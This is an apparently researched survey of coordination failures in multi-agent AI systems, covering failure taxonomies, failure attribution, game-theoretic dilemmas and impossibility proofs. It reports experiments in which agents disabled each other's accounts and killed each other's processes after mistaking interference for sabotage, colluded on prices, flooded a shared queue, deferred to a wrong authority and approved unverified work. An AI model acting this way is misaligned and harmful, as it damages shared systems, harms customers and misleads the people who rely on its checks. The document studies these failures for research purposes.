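# General mechanisms for coordination failures among AI agents

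## The question and the terms it needs

A coordination failure occurs when AI agents get a worse result as a group than they could have reached by acting jointly, even though each agent could do its own part. Such failures occur when several agents write one piece of software, book from one calendar or draw on one budget. Researchers have proposed many remedies, from software-enforced spending limits to extra agents that act as managers, but have usually tested each one on a few models and a few tasks. The open question is whether any remedy is general, meaning it would still work with other models, larger groups, different ways of communicating, new tasks or conflicting goals.

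*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives an example in which three agents share a programming job and a limit of 20 command runs. The Planner works out what needs doing, the Executor does it by running commands, and the Verifier judges whether the work is right. Every run has a good reason. For example, the Executor reruns a test after an edit, and the Verifier runs it once more before signing off. Yet the team makes about three times as many runs as the limit allows, because no agent is responsible for tracking the total. If the Executor has made 12 runs and the Verifier 9, each is below 20 but the team is already over the limit.

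The task comes from *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests that uses operating-system permissions to keep the roles apart. The Planner reads the full requirements but cannot touch the files. The Executor edits and tests the files but sees only a summary of the requirements. The Verifier reads the requirements and the Executor's evidence, then gives the verdict. Since no agent can do the whole job, they have to pass information to one another.

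### Agents, teams and failures

An agent is a language model, or another learned system, that acts through tools over many steps towards a goal. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe a loop: the agent plans, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. Around the model sits the harness, ordinary software that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and can refuse them. Whatever the harness puts into that input is the agent's context. Apart from what the model learned in training, the agent has nothing else to go on. (Words like "plan" describe behaviour here. As Reid and colleagues point out, they imply no human-like understanding or intent.)

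A multi-agent system contains two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know. The agents need not exchange messages; editing the same file or spending from the same budget is enough to link them. This matters because many such systems arise by accident. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, deliberately connected agents were still rare outside coding tools, but agents working for different employees could already interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

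Identifying a coordination failure requires two checks. One is whether each agent could do its own part. In one set of TeamBench runs, Verifiers that gave a verdict approved 49 percent of the submissions that an automatic grader rejected. A Verifier that cannot tell good work from bad is a weak component, and better coordination won't fix it. The distinction is not entirely clear here, though, because some of those Verifiers just repeated the Executor's claim that the work was complete.

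The other check is whether the group could have done better by acting jointly, and that needs a yardstick. The usual one is a single agent that has all the information and does everything itself. *Silo-Bench* (2026) turns the comparison into a number, the relative coordination cost:

relative coordination cost = 1 − (success rate of the team ÷ success rate of one agent)

If one agent solves 80 percent of the tasks and a team of five solves 60 percent, the team's success rate is 25 percent lower than the single agent's (1 − 60/80). *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) similarly uses only problems that one model can solve alone, so the problem's difficulty cannot explain a pair's failure.

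*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) extends the comparison to agents that serve different people. It compares a team of agents with a coordinator, a single agent that receives every user's request and acts for all of them. In a test with a shared computing budget, a coordinator running Claude Opus 5 reached 64 percent of the best possible result, and a team of agents running the same model reached 30 percent. The 34-point difference is the coordination failure. The remaining 36 points are excluded because even one well-informed agent failed to achieve them, so a team that matches the coordinator may still fall well short of what it could do.

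An emergent failure arises from the interaction between agents, and testing each agent alone does not reveal it. The overspent run limit is an example, because an Executor running alone does not share the limit with other agents. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) argues that single-agent tests cannot reliably predict such failures, since an agent can stay within its specification and still cause harm when its behaviour interacts badly with that of other agents.

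### What makes up a configuration

A configuration is one setting of everything that can vary in a group of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) represents an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω). A is the set of agents, each with its own model, tools and memory. E is the environment they share, C specifies who can communicate with whom, and Ω is the policy that orchestrates the work. The agents in each team the paper studied worked on a common task. When agents may serve different people, a configuration must also specify their goals and the resources they share. The seven things that can vary are then the models, number of agents, organisation, communication, task, shared resources and goals.

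In a peer-to-peer team, each agent does its own part and can message the others, and no agent is in charge. A team lead is an extra agent that directs or advises the team. Unlike a coordinator that takes over everything, it leaves the members with their own tasks or users. A protocol is a set of rules for who may act or send messages, when, and in what order.

Changing one entry can change the whole problem. If a new protocol makes the three agents with 20 runs work in strict turns and pass on the number of runs left, each agent knows that number when it acts, and the only uncertainty is whether it will hold back. If the original rules stay but the number of agents rises from three to fifty, at least thirty of them cannot make a single run within the limit. Somebody then has to choose which ones go without, and the number of pairs that might need to talk rises from three to 1,225. If there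 are still three agents but each works for a different customer, every run helps one customer at the expense of the others, and an agent that reports how many runs it needs has a reason to exaggerate.

A protocol can also create or remove a failure. Suppose two agents must each lock the same two files before editing either. One agent locks the first file and waits for the second, while the other locks the second and waits for the first. This is a deadlock, a state in which each agent waits for something another holds, so none can proceed. A rule that all agents lock the files in the same order prevents this, but it would not help with the run limit.

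### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree.

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same objective and still fail to fit their actions together. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win have symmetric goals, not the same objective. Hammond and colleagues illustrate miscoordination with two driving models, one trained on American rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and one trained on Indian conventions, under which they pull to the left. This pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, but the failure doesn't depend on a weak model, because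 each driver followed its own convention correctly. They lacked zero-shot coordination, the ability to work successfully with partners they had never trained or practised with. Too much similarity can also cause problems. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports an experiment in which 18 of 30 identical agents building a game each created a code branch with exactly the same name.

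Conflict here means any case in which agents with different but overlapping goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. It doesn't require hostility, but it can become hostile. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. The agents mistook the interference for sabotage and began disabling each other's accounts and killing each other's processes. The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

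Collusion is cooperation that people do not want because it comes at somebody else's expense. When Anthropic had agents compete as sellers and gave them a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Collusion is an emergent failure but not strictly a coordination failure, since the sellers coordinate very well. This report includes it because whatever helps agents coordinate may also help them collude.

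The three problems need different solutions. Communication should help a lot when agents share a goal. As Hammond and colleagues argue, one agent can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, since nobody gains by lying or deviating. When agents have different goals, an announcement may be a bluff, so a solution has to change what the agents gain or can do. When the problem is collusion, letting the agents communicate freely would make it worse.

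The argument about talk assumes that agents given a common goal will act on it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026) tested that assumption in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping and all had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 percent of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Neither o3 nor o3-mini is a current model, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's models. But the result gives some reason to doubt that miscoordination will tend to fade as general capabilities improve, which Hammond and colleagues thought was a reasonable hope.

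### Equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

Why different goals make trouble even for perfectly competent agents is easiest to see in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. These are the payoffs that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use, with player 1's payoff first in each pair:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
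|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |
| Player 1 defects | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

Two players each start with 1 point. A player who cooperates loses 1 point, and the other player gains 2. If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for player 1 either way, and the same holds for player 2, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

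A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0, but mutual cooperation is not, since switching to defection raises a player's payoff from 2 to 3. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. A social dilemma is a situation like this one, in which each agent gains by not cooperating but all would be better off if all cooperated.

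Choosing which side of the road to drive on has two equilibria, everyone on the left and everyone on the right. The only danger is a mixture, and once drivers have settled on a side, no one has a reason to switch. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a promise to cooperate doesn't remove the reason to defect, because defecting against a cooperator still yields 3 instead of 2.

The same incentives can arise in real systems. In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Requesting more often makes sense for each agent as long as the others do it too, but it ruins the queue for everyone. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports that agents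 pursuing their own objectives within the rules settled into equilibria that harmed the system as a whole.

### Three meanings of "general"

Here, a mechanism is any feature of the agents' environment, rules, incentives, instructions or training that is designed to prevent coordination failures. People who ask for a general mechanism may be asking for different things.

The most demanding is a universal guarantee, which is a proof that a mechanism prevents a failure in every configuration of a stated class. For example, suppose a harness counts command runs and refuses the twenty-first. The total cannot pass 20, whichever models are used, however many agents there are and whatever they tell each other, provided that every run goes through the harness and its count is right. Those two conditions define the stated class. The guarantee covers only the limit, so a team can respect it and never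 finish its task. Successful trials cannot establish such a guarantee, however many there are. It requires a proof and some reason to believe that the real system meets the proof's assumptions, and a single counterexample within the class refutes it.

Some one-shot games have an equilibrium that leaves every player worse off than another combination of actions would. Tewolde and colleagues prove that, in all such games, several mechanisms, including binding contracts, can make the better result an equilibrium too. But everyone defecting remains an equilibrium in the social dilemmas they study, so the theorem shows that agents can sustain cooperation once they reach it, but not that they will reach it.

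A transferable remedy is one fixed mechanism that improves results in most configurations where people try it, though it is not guaranteed to do so. The evidence has to come from experiments that apply the mechanism, unchanged, to configurations its designers did not use to develop it, with other models, group sizes and tasks. The results should include the cases where it made things worse. The comparison must also be fair. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when one design gives its agents more context or more tool calls than its rival, a better score may reflect the extra information and have little to do with coordination. Paliskara and colleagues call their own remedies effective but "environment-specific". Remedies for the faults of particular settings may or may not work in others, and the only way to find out is to test them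 there.

A selection procedure is a general method for choosing or building a suitable mechanism for each configuration, so the mechanism may differ each time. It should be judged by how well its choices work in configurations that were not used to develop it. In their study of scaling, Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 260 configurations and report that it identified the best of five ways of organising the agents in 87 percent of held-out cases. The same model explained only about 37 percent of the variation in how well the systems performed, so picking the best option was much easier than predicting its performance. The 87 percent figure also needs to be compared with a baseline, such as the score from always picking the same organisation.

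A crude way to select a mechanism is to try every available one and keep the best. This nearly always works, but the trials must be practical to run, and the configuration must stay the same long enough for the result to remain valid.

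## Which failures recur across agent systems

One mechanism can prevent failures in many configurations only if the failures are similar enough for the same fix to work. The main evidence on this comes from people who read records of failed runs and sort the failures into types. If systems with different builders and tasks keep failing in the same dozen or so ways, a small set of fixes might cover most of the failures. But these types usually describe symptoms, so failures of the same type may have different causes and need different fixes.

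### How MAST sorts failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which several later studies use as a starting point. Annotators read more than 150 records of runs, many of them thousands of lines long, without deciding on failure types beforehand. They labelled every problem they saw, compared new labels with old ones, and stopped when further records produced nothing new. The records came from five systems. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, with agents as programmers, testers and so on. HyperAgent has a planner that directs agents searching and editing code. AppWorld has a supervisor whose agents each operate one service, such as email or music. AG2 is a general toolkit, used here for maths problems.

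How many types there are is partly a matter of choice. An earlier version of the study, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18. The 2025 version has 14, in three groups. The percentages are shares of all the failures found in a little over 200 runs:

| Group | Failure types |
|---|---|
| Specification issues (41.8%) | Repeating steps (17.1%), disobeying the task specification (11.0%), not recognising when to stop (9.8%), losing the conversation history (3.3%), disobeying the role specification (0.5%) |
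| Inter-agent misalignment (36.9%) | Acting against one's own reasoning (14.0%), failing to ask for clarification (11.7%), drifting off the task (7.2%), restarting the conversation (2.3%), withholding information (1.7%), ignoring another agent's input (0.2%) |
| Task verification (21.3%) | Stopping too early (7.8%), no or incomplete verification (6.8%), incorrect verification (6.7%) |

Many of these are not clearly coordination failures, since an agent can repeat a step or act against its own reasoning without a partner. The two types that most obviously need a second agent, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, make up less than 2 percent of the total. Cemri and colleagues counted a run as a failure if it missed the task's objective, and did not ask whether a single agent would have met it.

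A taxonomy is only useful if different people apply it in the same way. To check this, three annotators separately labelled the same runs, and Cemri and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters because most failure types are absent from most runs. If two annotators each reported a failure type in a random 10 percent of runs, they would agree on 82 percent of runs by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

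On the first five runs, the annotators' agreement (kappa) was only 0.24. They then rewrote the definitions, splitting some types and merging others, and kappa was 0.92 on five new runs and 0.84 on another five. Cemri and colleagues report the average of those two rounds, 0.88. That is strong agreement, but it was measured on ten runs from the same systems used to develop the definitions.

Labelling runs by hand took each annotator more than 20 hours, so Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model to label the rest. Given the definitions and some worked examples, o1 matched the human labels 94 percent of the time (kappa 0.77). It found about 77 percent of the failures the annotators found, and about 17 percent of the failures it reported were false alarms. Without the examples, kappa fell to 0.58. The public dataset has since grown to 1,642 labelled runs from seven systems.

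The two additional systems, OpenManus and Magentic-One, were used to test whether the labels work beyond the systems they came from. OpenManus answered exam questions, and Magentic-One did research tasks involving websites and files. With the definitions unchanged, agreement measured by kappa was 0.79. The paper describes this number in one place as agreement between people and in another as agreement between the automatic annotator and people, so it is better evidence for the definitions than for the annotator. It is still decent evidence that people can recognise the same failure types in systems they have not seen before.

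Six of the systems, running on GPT-4o and Claude 3 models, failed between 41 and 87 percent of their tasks. These rates are now out of date, and most cannot be compared with one another because only ChatDev and MetaGPT worked on the same set of tasks. The mix of failures, which is more relevant today, differed by system. AppWorld's agents often stopped too early, while OpenManus repeated steps. HyperAgent both repeated steps and approved wrong results. *MAESTRO* (2026), a more recent test suite, found that the mix also depends on the model.

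Other taxonomies partly agree. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, collected over sixty failure categories from 27 papers and merged them into six clusters. They are somewhat reassured that teams working separately had drawn similar distinctions. I would treat this agreement cautiously, as they do, because the same three people decided which categories overlapped, and only two of the papers were mainly about coordination.

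*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* tried to classify three failures of forecasting teams using MAST. Two fitted well, but the third, in which agents settled on a midpoint between their estimates, had no clean match. MAST fits even less well when agents serve different users. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), some MAST failure types cannot arise in that setting, and some new ones appear.

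### What happened when the researchers tried repairs

Cemri and colleagues used the taxonomy to choose repairs for two of the systems. One kind of repair rewrote the prompts. ChatDev's agents got clearer role descriptions, and AG2's got better-structured instructions with a section on verification. The other kind changed the organisation. ChatDev gained an extra check of whether the program met its high-level objective, and AG2's original pair of agents gave way to a problem solver, a coder and a verifier. The scores are percentages of tasks solved:

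| System and tasks | Before | Better prompts | New organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, small programs such as chess | 25.0 | 34.4 | 40.6 |
| ChatDev, short Python functions | 89.6 | 90.3 | 91.5 |
| AG2 with GPT-4, maths problems | 84.75 | 89.75 | 85.50 |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, maths problems | 84.25 | 89.00 | 88.83 |

Cemri and colleagues credit the gains to the design of the system, since the model stayed the same before and after each repair. But they concluded that such repairs are not enough. Even with the better of the two, ChatDev still failed on most of the small programs, although working examples of them are common online. It barely improved on tasks it already did well, and no repair eliminated all the failure types.

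When a user asked ChatDev for a standard Wordle game with a daily word, it used a small fixed word list, and it did so again after being explicitly told not to. ChatDev's code-review agent mostly checked whether the program compiled and had comments, and a chess program that accepted illegal moves passed every review. Adding a reviewer or describing its role more clearly does little good if the reviewer doesn't test whether the program works correctly.

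These results are limited evidence, though, because ChatDev's gains on the small programs amount to three and five extra programs out of 32. Elsewhere in the same paper, ChatDev without the fixes scores 33.3 percent on this kind of task, almost as much as it scored in this experiment with better prompts. The paper conjectures that better models won't fix these problems, but the experiment can't test that because it holds the model fixed.

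### Finding the agent and the step

A failure type does not tell a developer where to make the repair. Failure attribution is the task of finding which agent, at which step, caused a run to fail. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, give the usual definition. A step is decisive if correcting it, and letting the run continue from there, would have turned failure into success. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts:

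decisive step = the smallest i for which the run succeeds once step i is corrected

For example, a team has to count the films that appear in two rankings. At step 12 one agent retrieves a correct table. The decisive step is 16, where another agent overlooks a film in that table. At step 19 the team answers five instead of six.

The standard test, Who&When, dates from 2025 and contains 184 failed runs in which experts marked the agent and step responsible for the failure. The simplest method is to give a model the whole record and ask it to identify both. Liao and colleagues report that GPT-4o, used this way, found the right agent in 48 percent of the 58 runs from Magentic-One and the right step in 5 percent. Random guessing would get 12 and 4 percent. In the other 126 runs, which came from automatically assembled teams, GPT-4o found the right step 16 percent of the time, slightly less often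 than random guessing would.

Newer models alone have not changed these results much. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simple method with GLM-5.2, a 2026 model, and found the right agent in 62.5 percent of all 184 runs and the exact step in 17.9 percent. With the same model, DeFA's own method reached 72.3 and 52.7 percent. It first maps which earlier steps each step took information from. Then it picks out suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and asks the model which correction would have prevented the failure. A month later, *CoLFA* (2026) reported beating the most accurate competing method by 1.84 to 3.26 percent while processing 66 to 90 percent less text.

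The best scores come from a newer test, Who&When Pro, in which researchers plant a known error in the run. Deng and colleagues' method found the right agent in 85.4 percent of cases and the exact step in 80.3 percent. It named the right kind of error in only 41 percent, which was still the best result of any method compared. A developer choosing a remedy may need to know the kind of error more than its location.

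The accuracy of these tools also depends on the model they run on. Liao and colleagues' method found the exact step in 50 percent of the 126 runs when it used GPT-4o, but in only about 40 percent with each of three newer open-weight models.

A deeper problem is the target itself, which is a single agent and a single decisive step. Who&When relies on experts' judgements of what a correction would have changed, without rerunning the task to check. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) starts from the view that one failure can have several defensible explanations, and collects judgements from more than one perspective. Some coordination failures have no decisive step, but a method that must name one agent and one step will do so anyway. When the three agents with a shared limit of 20 command runs made about 60, cancelling any single run would still have left them far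 over the limit.

### Conformity, collusion and deference

In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (March 2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues looked for failures that resemble those of human groups. They simulated 15 suspected risks, such as price collusion and deference to authority. For each risk, they defined failure in advance, then varied features of the interaction, such as the incentives or the number of agents holding a view. Most conditions had three to ten runs, so the results show that these failures can happen but give only a rough idea of how often.

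In the collusion test, three sellers offered identical goods that cost 10 to make, and the cheapest seller won each round. They could send one another messages, but no prompt mentioned fixing prices. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusive if prices drifted upwards over ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more. One of five runs was collusive with plain instructions, none of five when the prompt also included advice to value long-term returns, and three of five when it added a patient, reward-seeking personality.

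In a test of conformity, a moderator had to choose between two repairs for a faulty phone. Seven analysts, relying on customer reviews, favoured slowing down the processor. Three engineers had found the real cause, a software bug, and favoured a patch. In all four runs where the moderator started out on the engineers' side, it ended up siding with the analysts. When it started out on the analysts' side, it ended up there in only two of four runs, which is odd if the majority swayed it.

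In a second conformity test, ten agents assessed a false news story and a summarising agent gave the final verdict, which was wrong in six of ten runs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the summariser may have followed a misguided majority. That could explain at most two of the six errors, because in the other four runs more agents had called the story fake than true.

The clearest result is that agents deferred to an authority who was wrong. Five agents prepared a medical treatment plan in sequence. The second recommended the correct plan, and the third, playing a biased senior doctor, recommended a wrong one. With neutral instructions, the last two agents chose the correct plan in all ten runs. When their instructions described the doctor as highly experienced, they chose the wrong plan in all ten, even though those instructions included a warning that authorities can be mistaken.

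Huang and colleagues conclude that safeguards applied to single agents cannot prevent these risks on their own. They report that agents warned against collusion or unfairness may still exploit the situation if they benefit from doing so and nothing in the environment stops them. The medical test partly supports this conclusion, because the fourth agent was supposed to audit the plan but passed on the error. However, removing the praise for the doctor from two agents' instructions eliminated every error in that test, so changes to individual agents can sometimes be enough.

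In another of their tests, a remedy stopped working when some tasks became less attractive. Three agents had to divide three tasks among themselves, and each sought the tasks with the best reward for the time they took. With vague instructions to consider the system's interest, they failed to cover all the tasks in three of six runs. Huang and colleagues then warned the agents that the whole project would fail unless somebody took every task, and failures dropped to one in six. But when they made one or two of the tasks much less attractive, the agents failed in five of six runs despite the same warning.

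### When one label has several causes

A failure's label may be of little help in choosing a fix. In one of Cemri and colleagues' examples, a supervisor tells a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent has learned from the documentation that the username is a phone number, but does not tell the supervisor. The supervisor does not ask, and the login keeps failing. Cemri and colleagues label this "withholding information", although "failing to ask for clarification" would also fit. A rule that agents must report such requirements might solve the problem, but so might giving the supervisor the documentation or having the harness reject an email address in that field.

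In other cases, the same missing information might have a different cause. Cemri and colleagues note that an agent may have ignored a message or missed the relevant text in a long context. A rule about reporting would not help an agent that overlooked the report. Cemri and colleagues also warn that automatic annotators may confuse failure types with similar symptoms. When *MAESTRO* had three additional models judge the same failed runs, the models disagreed about the causes.

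In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) examined 242 runs that had the MAST label "inter-agent misalignment" to see whether an agent had misjudged what a partner knew, believed or was supposed to do. Only 39 were clear cases. They had already excluded another 258 runs from AG2 because the partner in those runs was a program that only executed code and had no beliefs to misjudge. They confirmed this in all eight of the excluded runs they checked individually.

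The pattern also changed with the model. Among MetaGPT runs with this label, 28 of 53 were clear cases when the agents used GPT-4o, 4 of 47 when they used Claude, and none of 86 when they used CodeLlama. Training agents to keep better track of what their partners know might therefore help one version of MetaGPT a lot and another hardly at all. Ishfaq and Melo also rejected runs whose records were too unclear to turn into a test question, so the counts are not a full breakdown of causes. They still show that a shared label is weak evidence that two failures have the same cause, even within one system.

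The benefit of a repair can also depend on the model. In AG2, better prompts added about five points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Reorganising the agents added 4.6 points with GPT-4o but less than one with GPT-4 on the same tasks.

A diagnostic method can be useful across systems even if it leads to a different repair each time. Deng and colleagues fed their diagnoses into Trace2Skill, which turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for later ones. Accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's usual process. The method of finding errors carried over from case to case, but Trace2Skill wrote new instructions each time, so the method is closer to a way of selecting repairs than to a repair that transfers between systems.

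## What no coordination mechanism can guarantee

Under certain conditions, nothing the agents do can prevent a coordination failure every time. Researchers proved most of the results below decades before language models existed, and the proofs apply to any agents, however capable. But the proofs depend on their assumptions, and changing a single assumption often makes the problem solvable.

### Two generals and a messenger

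Suppose two agents are upgrading a live service. One has to switch the database to a new format, and the other has to switch the program that reads it. If only one switches, the service breaks. They can message each other, but any message may go missing. Can they make sure they switch together or not at all?

In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) analyse the traditional version of this problem, which computer scientists call coordinated attack. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no prior plan and can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or captured. Neither will attack without being sure that the other will too.

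General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows it, so A won't attack yet. B therefore sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives. Now A knows that B has the plan, but B can't tell whether the acknowledgement got through, and B knows that A won't attack without it. So A acknowledges the acknowledgement, but A can't tell whether that message got through either. However many messages arrive, the sender of the latest one can't be sure that it did.

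A cleverer protocol would not help. Suppose a protocol guaranteed that either both generals attack or neither does, and consider the run with the fewest delivered messages in which both attack. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would also attack if it were lost. The other general would then have to attack without receiving it. Both would therefore attack with one fewer message delivered, which contradicts the choice of run. The argument does not cover a run in which no messages arrive, but generals without a plan would not attack in that case. Halpern and Moses conclude that under any protocol that prevents a general from attacking alone, neither general ever attacks.

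The generals lack common knowledge, which requires that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds at most one of these levels, and guaranteed joint action needs all of them. An agent knows a fact, in this strict sense, if the fact is true in every situation that fits what the agent has observed, so better reasoning can't add to what it knows.

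Reliable delivery does not always give agents common knowledge. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and the agents have no common clock. The sender has to wait a second to be sure that the receiver has the message. The receiver can't tell whether the message was delayed, so it has to wait a second after receiving it to be sure that the sender knows it arrived. Each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another second, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the agents never reach it. If the delay is always exactly one second, they have common knowledge after one second. The same is true if they share a clock and the message includes the time it was sent.

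Few tasks need agents to act at exactly the same moment. If every message reaches everyone within a known window, the agents can guarantee to act within that window of one another, which is usually good enough. If messages may disappear, no protocol can guarantee that the second agent will ever follow, but a protocol can make it very likely. For example, if six copies of a message each have an independent 10 percent chance of going missing, the chance of losing them all is one in a million. In practice the losses may not be independent, because congestion that stops one copy may well stop all six. Halpern (2018) points out in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, an essay based on a talk from 2000, that messages often go missing because of congestion, whose probability is very hard to estimate.

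Shared memory can also give agents common knowledge. Halpern and Moses note that when all the agents' knowledge comes from one common memory, anything one of them knows is common knowledge. An agent that looks at a shared file only occasionally doesn't meet this condition, since the others can't be sure when it last looked. For the two agents upgrading a service, it would be simpler to have the harness make both switches in a single operation, so that neither agent has to be sure the other will switch.

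### A silent agent may be slow or dead

Agents often need to agree on something, such as which of two designs to build, without having to act at the same moment. This is called the consensus problem. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can always solve it if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one agent may crash. Halpern explains that the problem is hard because agents cannot tell whether a silent agent has crashed or is just slow.

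The proof starts by showing that the outcome may not be fixed at the start. The possible starting points can be arranged in a line, from everyone preferring design A to everyone preferring design B, with each differing from the next in only one agent's preference. The group must choose A at one end and B at the other. If every starting point had a fixed outcome, two neighbours somewhere on the line would lead to different designs. But the agent whose preference differs between them might crash before sending anything. The other agents would then see no difference between the two starting points and would make the same choice in both, so at least one starting point has no fixed outcome.

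The rest of the proof shows that delays can keep the outcome open. If they couldn't, there would have to be a moment when the outcome depended on one agent's next step, such as which of two messages it handled first. If that agent then went quiet, the others would have to decide without it, because it might have crashed. But it might only be slow, and they couldn't see which step it had taken, so any decision would be wrong for one of the steps it could have taken. No such moment can exist, so an unlucky sequence of delays can keep the group undecided forever, even if no agent crashes and every message eventually arrives.

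Timeouts help because they assume that a working agent replies within a known time, which the theorem does not. Under that assumption, if at most *t* agents can crash, the agents can reach agreement by passing on everything they have heard for *t* + 1 rounds and then applying the same rule, such as "choose A if anyone preferred A". For example, suppose there are three agents and one may crash. If agent 1 crashes after telling only agent 2 its preference, agent 2 tells agent 3 in the second round. For a preference to reach only some of the surviving agents, a different agent would have to crash in each of the *t* + 1 rounds, but at most *t* can crash.

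The assumption can easily be false for AI agents, which may spend ten minutes or several hours on a tool call. If the others give up on a slow agent and reassign its work, two agents may edit the same files. Widely used consensus protocols, such as Paxos and Raft, use timeouts only to decide when to try again, so a wrong guess about which participant has crashed can delay the decision but can't produce two different ones.

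Ben-Or and Rabin each showed in 1983 that agents can also reach agreement, with a probability as close to 1 as desired, if they sometimes choose at random. Delays prevent agreement only when they fit what the agents will do next. Nobody can keep predicting coin flips, and eventually enough of the flips match for the agents to agree. Language models choose their words partly at random, but this doesn't protect them by itself, because randomness helps only as part of a protocol that stops agents from settling on different answers in the meantime.

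These results concern agents that follow the protocol until they stop. Agents that send false or contradictory messages are harder to deal with. Halpern reports that, even with reliable timing, agreement is possible only if fewer than a third of the agents are faulty in this way, so a group needs at least four agents to tolerate one faulty member. Unforgeable signatures relax this limit because they prevent an agent from misreporting what another agent told it. Agents that agree may still be wrong, since consensus only requires them to reach the same answer.

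### When the deciding fact is missing

The generals problem and the consensus problem are about passing information on. Heng asks what a team can do when no member has the information. Heng's theorem is that a team can guarantee a valid action exactly when, for everything it might observe, at least one action is valid in every situation that would produce that observation.

This is true because the team's choice depends only on what it observes, so it makes the same choice in all look-alike situations, and that choice has to be valid in each of them. Conversely, if some action is valid in all of them, the team can take it. More discussion can't help, because the agents compute every message from what some of them have already seen, so the conversation comes out the same in every look-alike situation.

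Choosing at random helps a little. Suppose there are three look-alike situations, each of which needs a different action. If the team picks those actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ ≤ 1, so the smallest of the three is at most 1/3.

When *k* situations look alike and no two share a valid action, no team can guarantee a success rate above 1/*k*. With three such situations, a team can reach this limit by picking a valid action for each and choosing among the three with equal probability. The limit is higher when valid actions overlap. If three situations allow {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, no single action works in all of them, but choosing a, b or c with equal probability succeeds two thirds of the time.

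Heng tested this in 40 pairs of tasks. Each task was a log of 60 events in which three teams made, reversed and reapplied changes to one setting, and the agent had to name the version now in force. In one copy of each task the last event was visible. In the other copy Heng hid it, which left three possible histories with three different answers. The model, GPT-6 Sol, solved all 40 tasks whenever it could see the event. These are the results with the event hidden, where guessing would get about 13 right:

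| What the agents had | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Low, medium or high reasoning effort | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
| A planner and a verifier | 13 of 40 |
| A majority vote over five attempts | 13 of 39 |
| A search tool that could not reveal the event | 13 of 40 |
| A search tool that could read the event | 40 of 40 |
| One sentence stating the current version | 40 of 40 |

The best score without the missing fact, 17, is not significantly better than guessing. The model's stated confidence did reflect the problem, falling from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45. A repeat on 80 new tasks with two Anthropic models gave similar results. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 both solved all 80 when told the current version. Without it, Opus solved 13 to 21 and Haiku 0 to 6, while guessing would have solved about 27. In 76 of the 80 tasks, Haiku answered as if the hidden event had changed nothing, which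 was never true.

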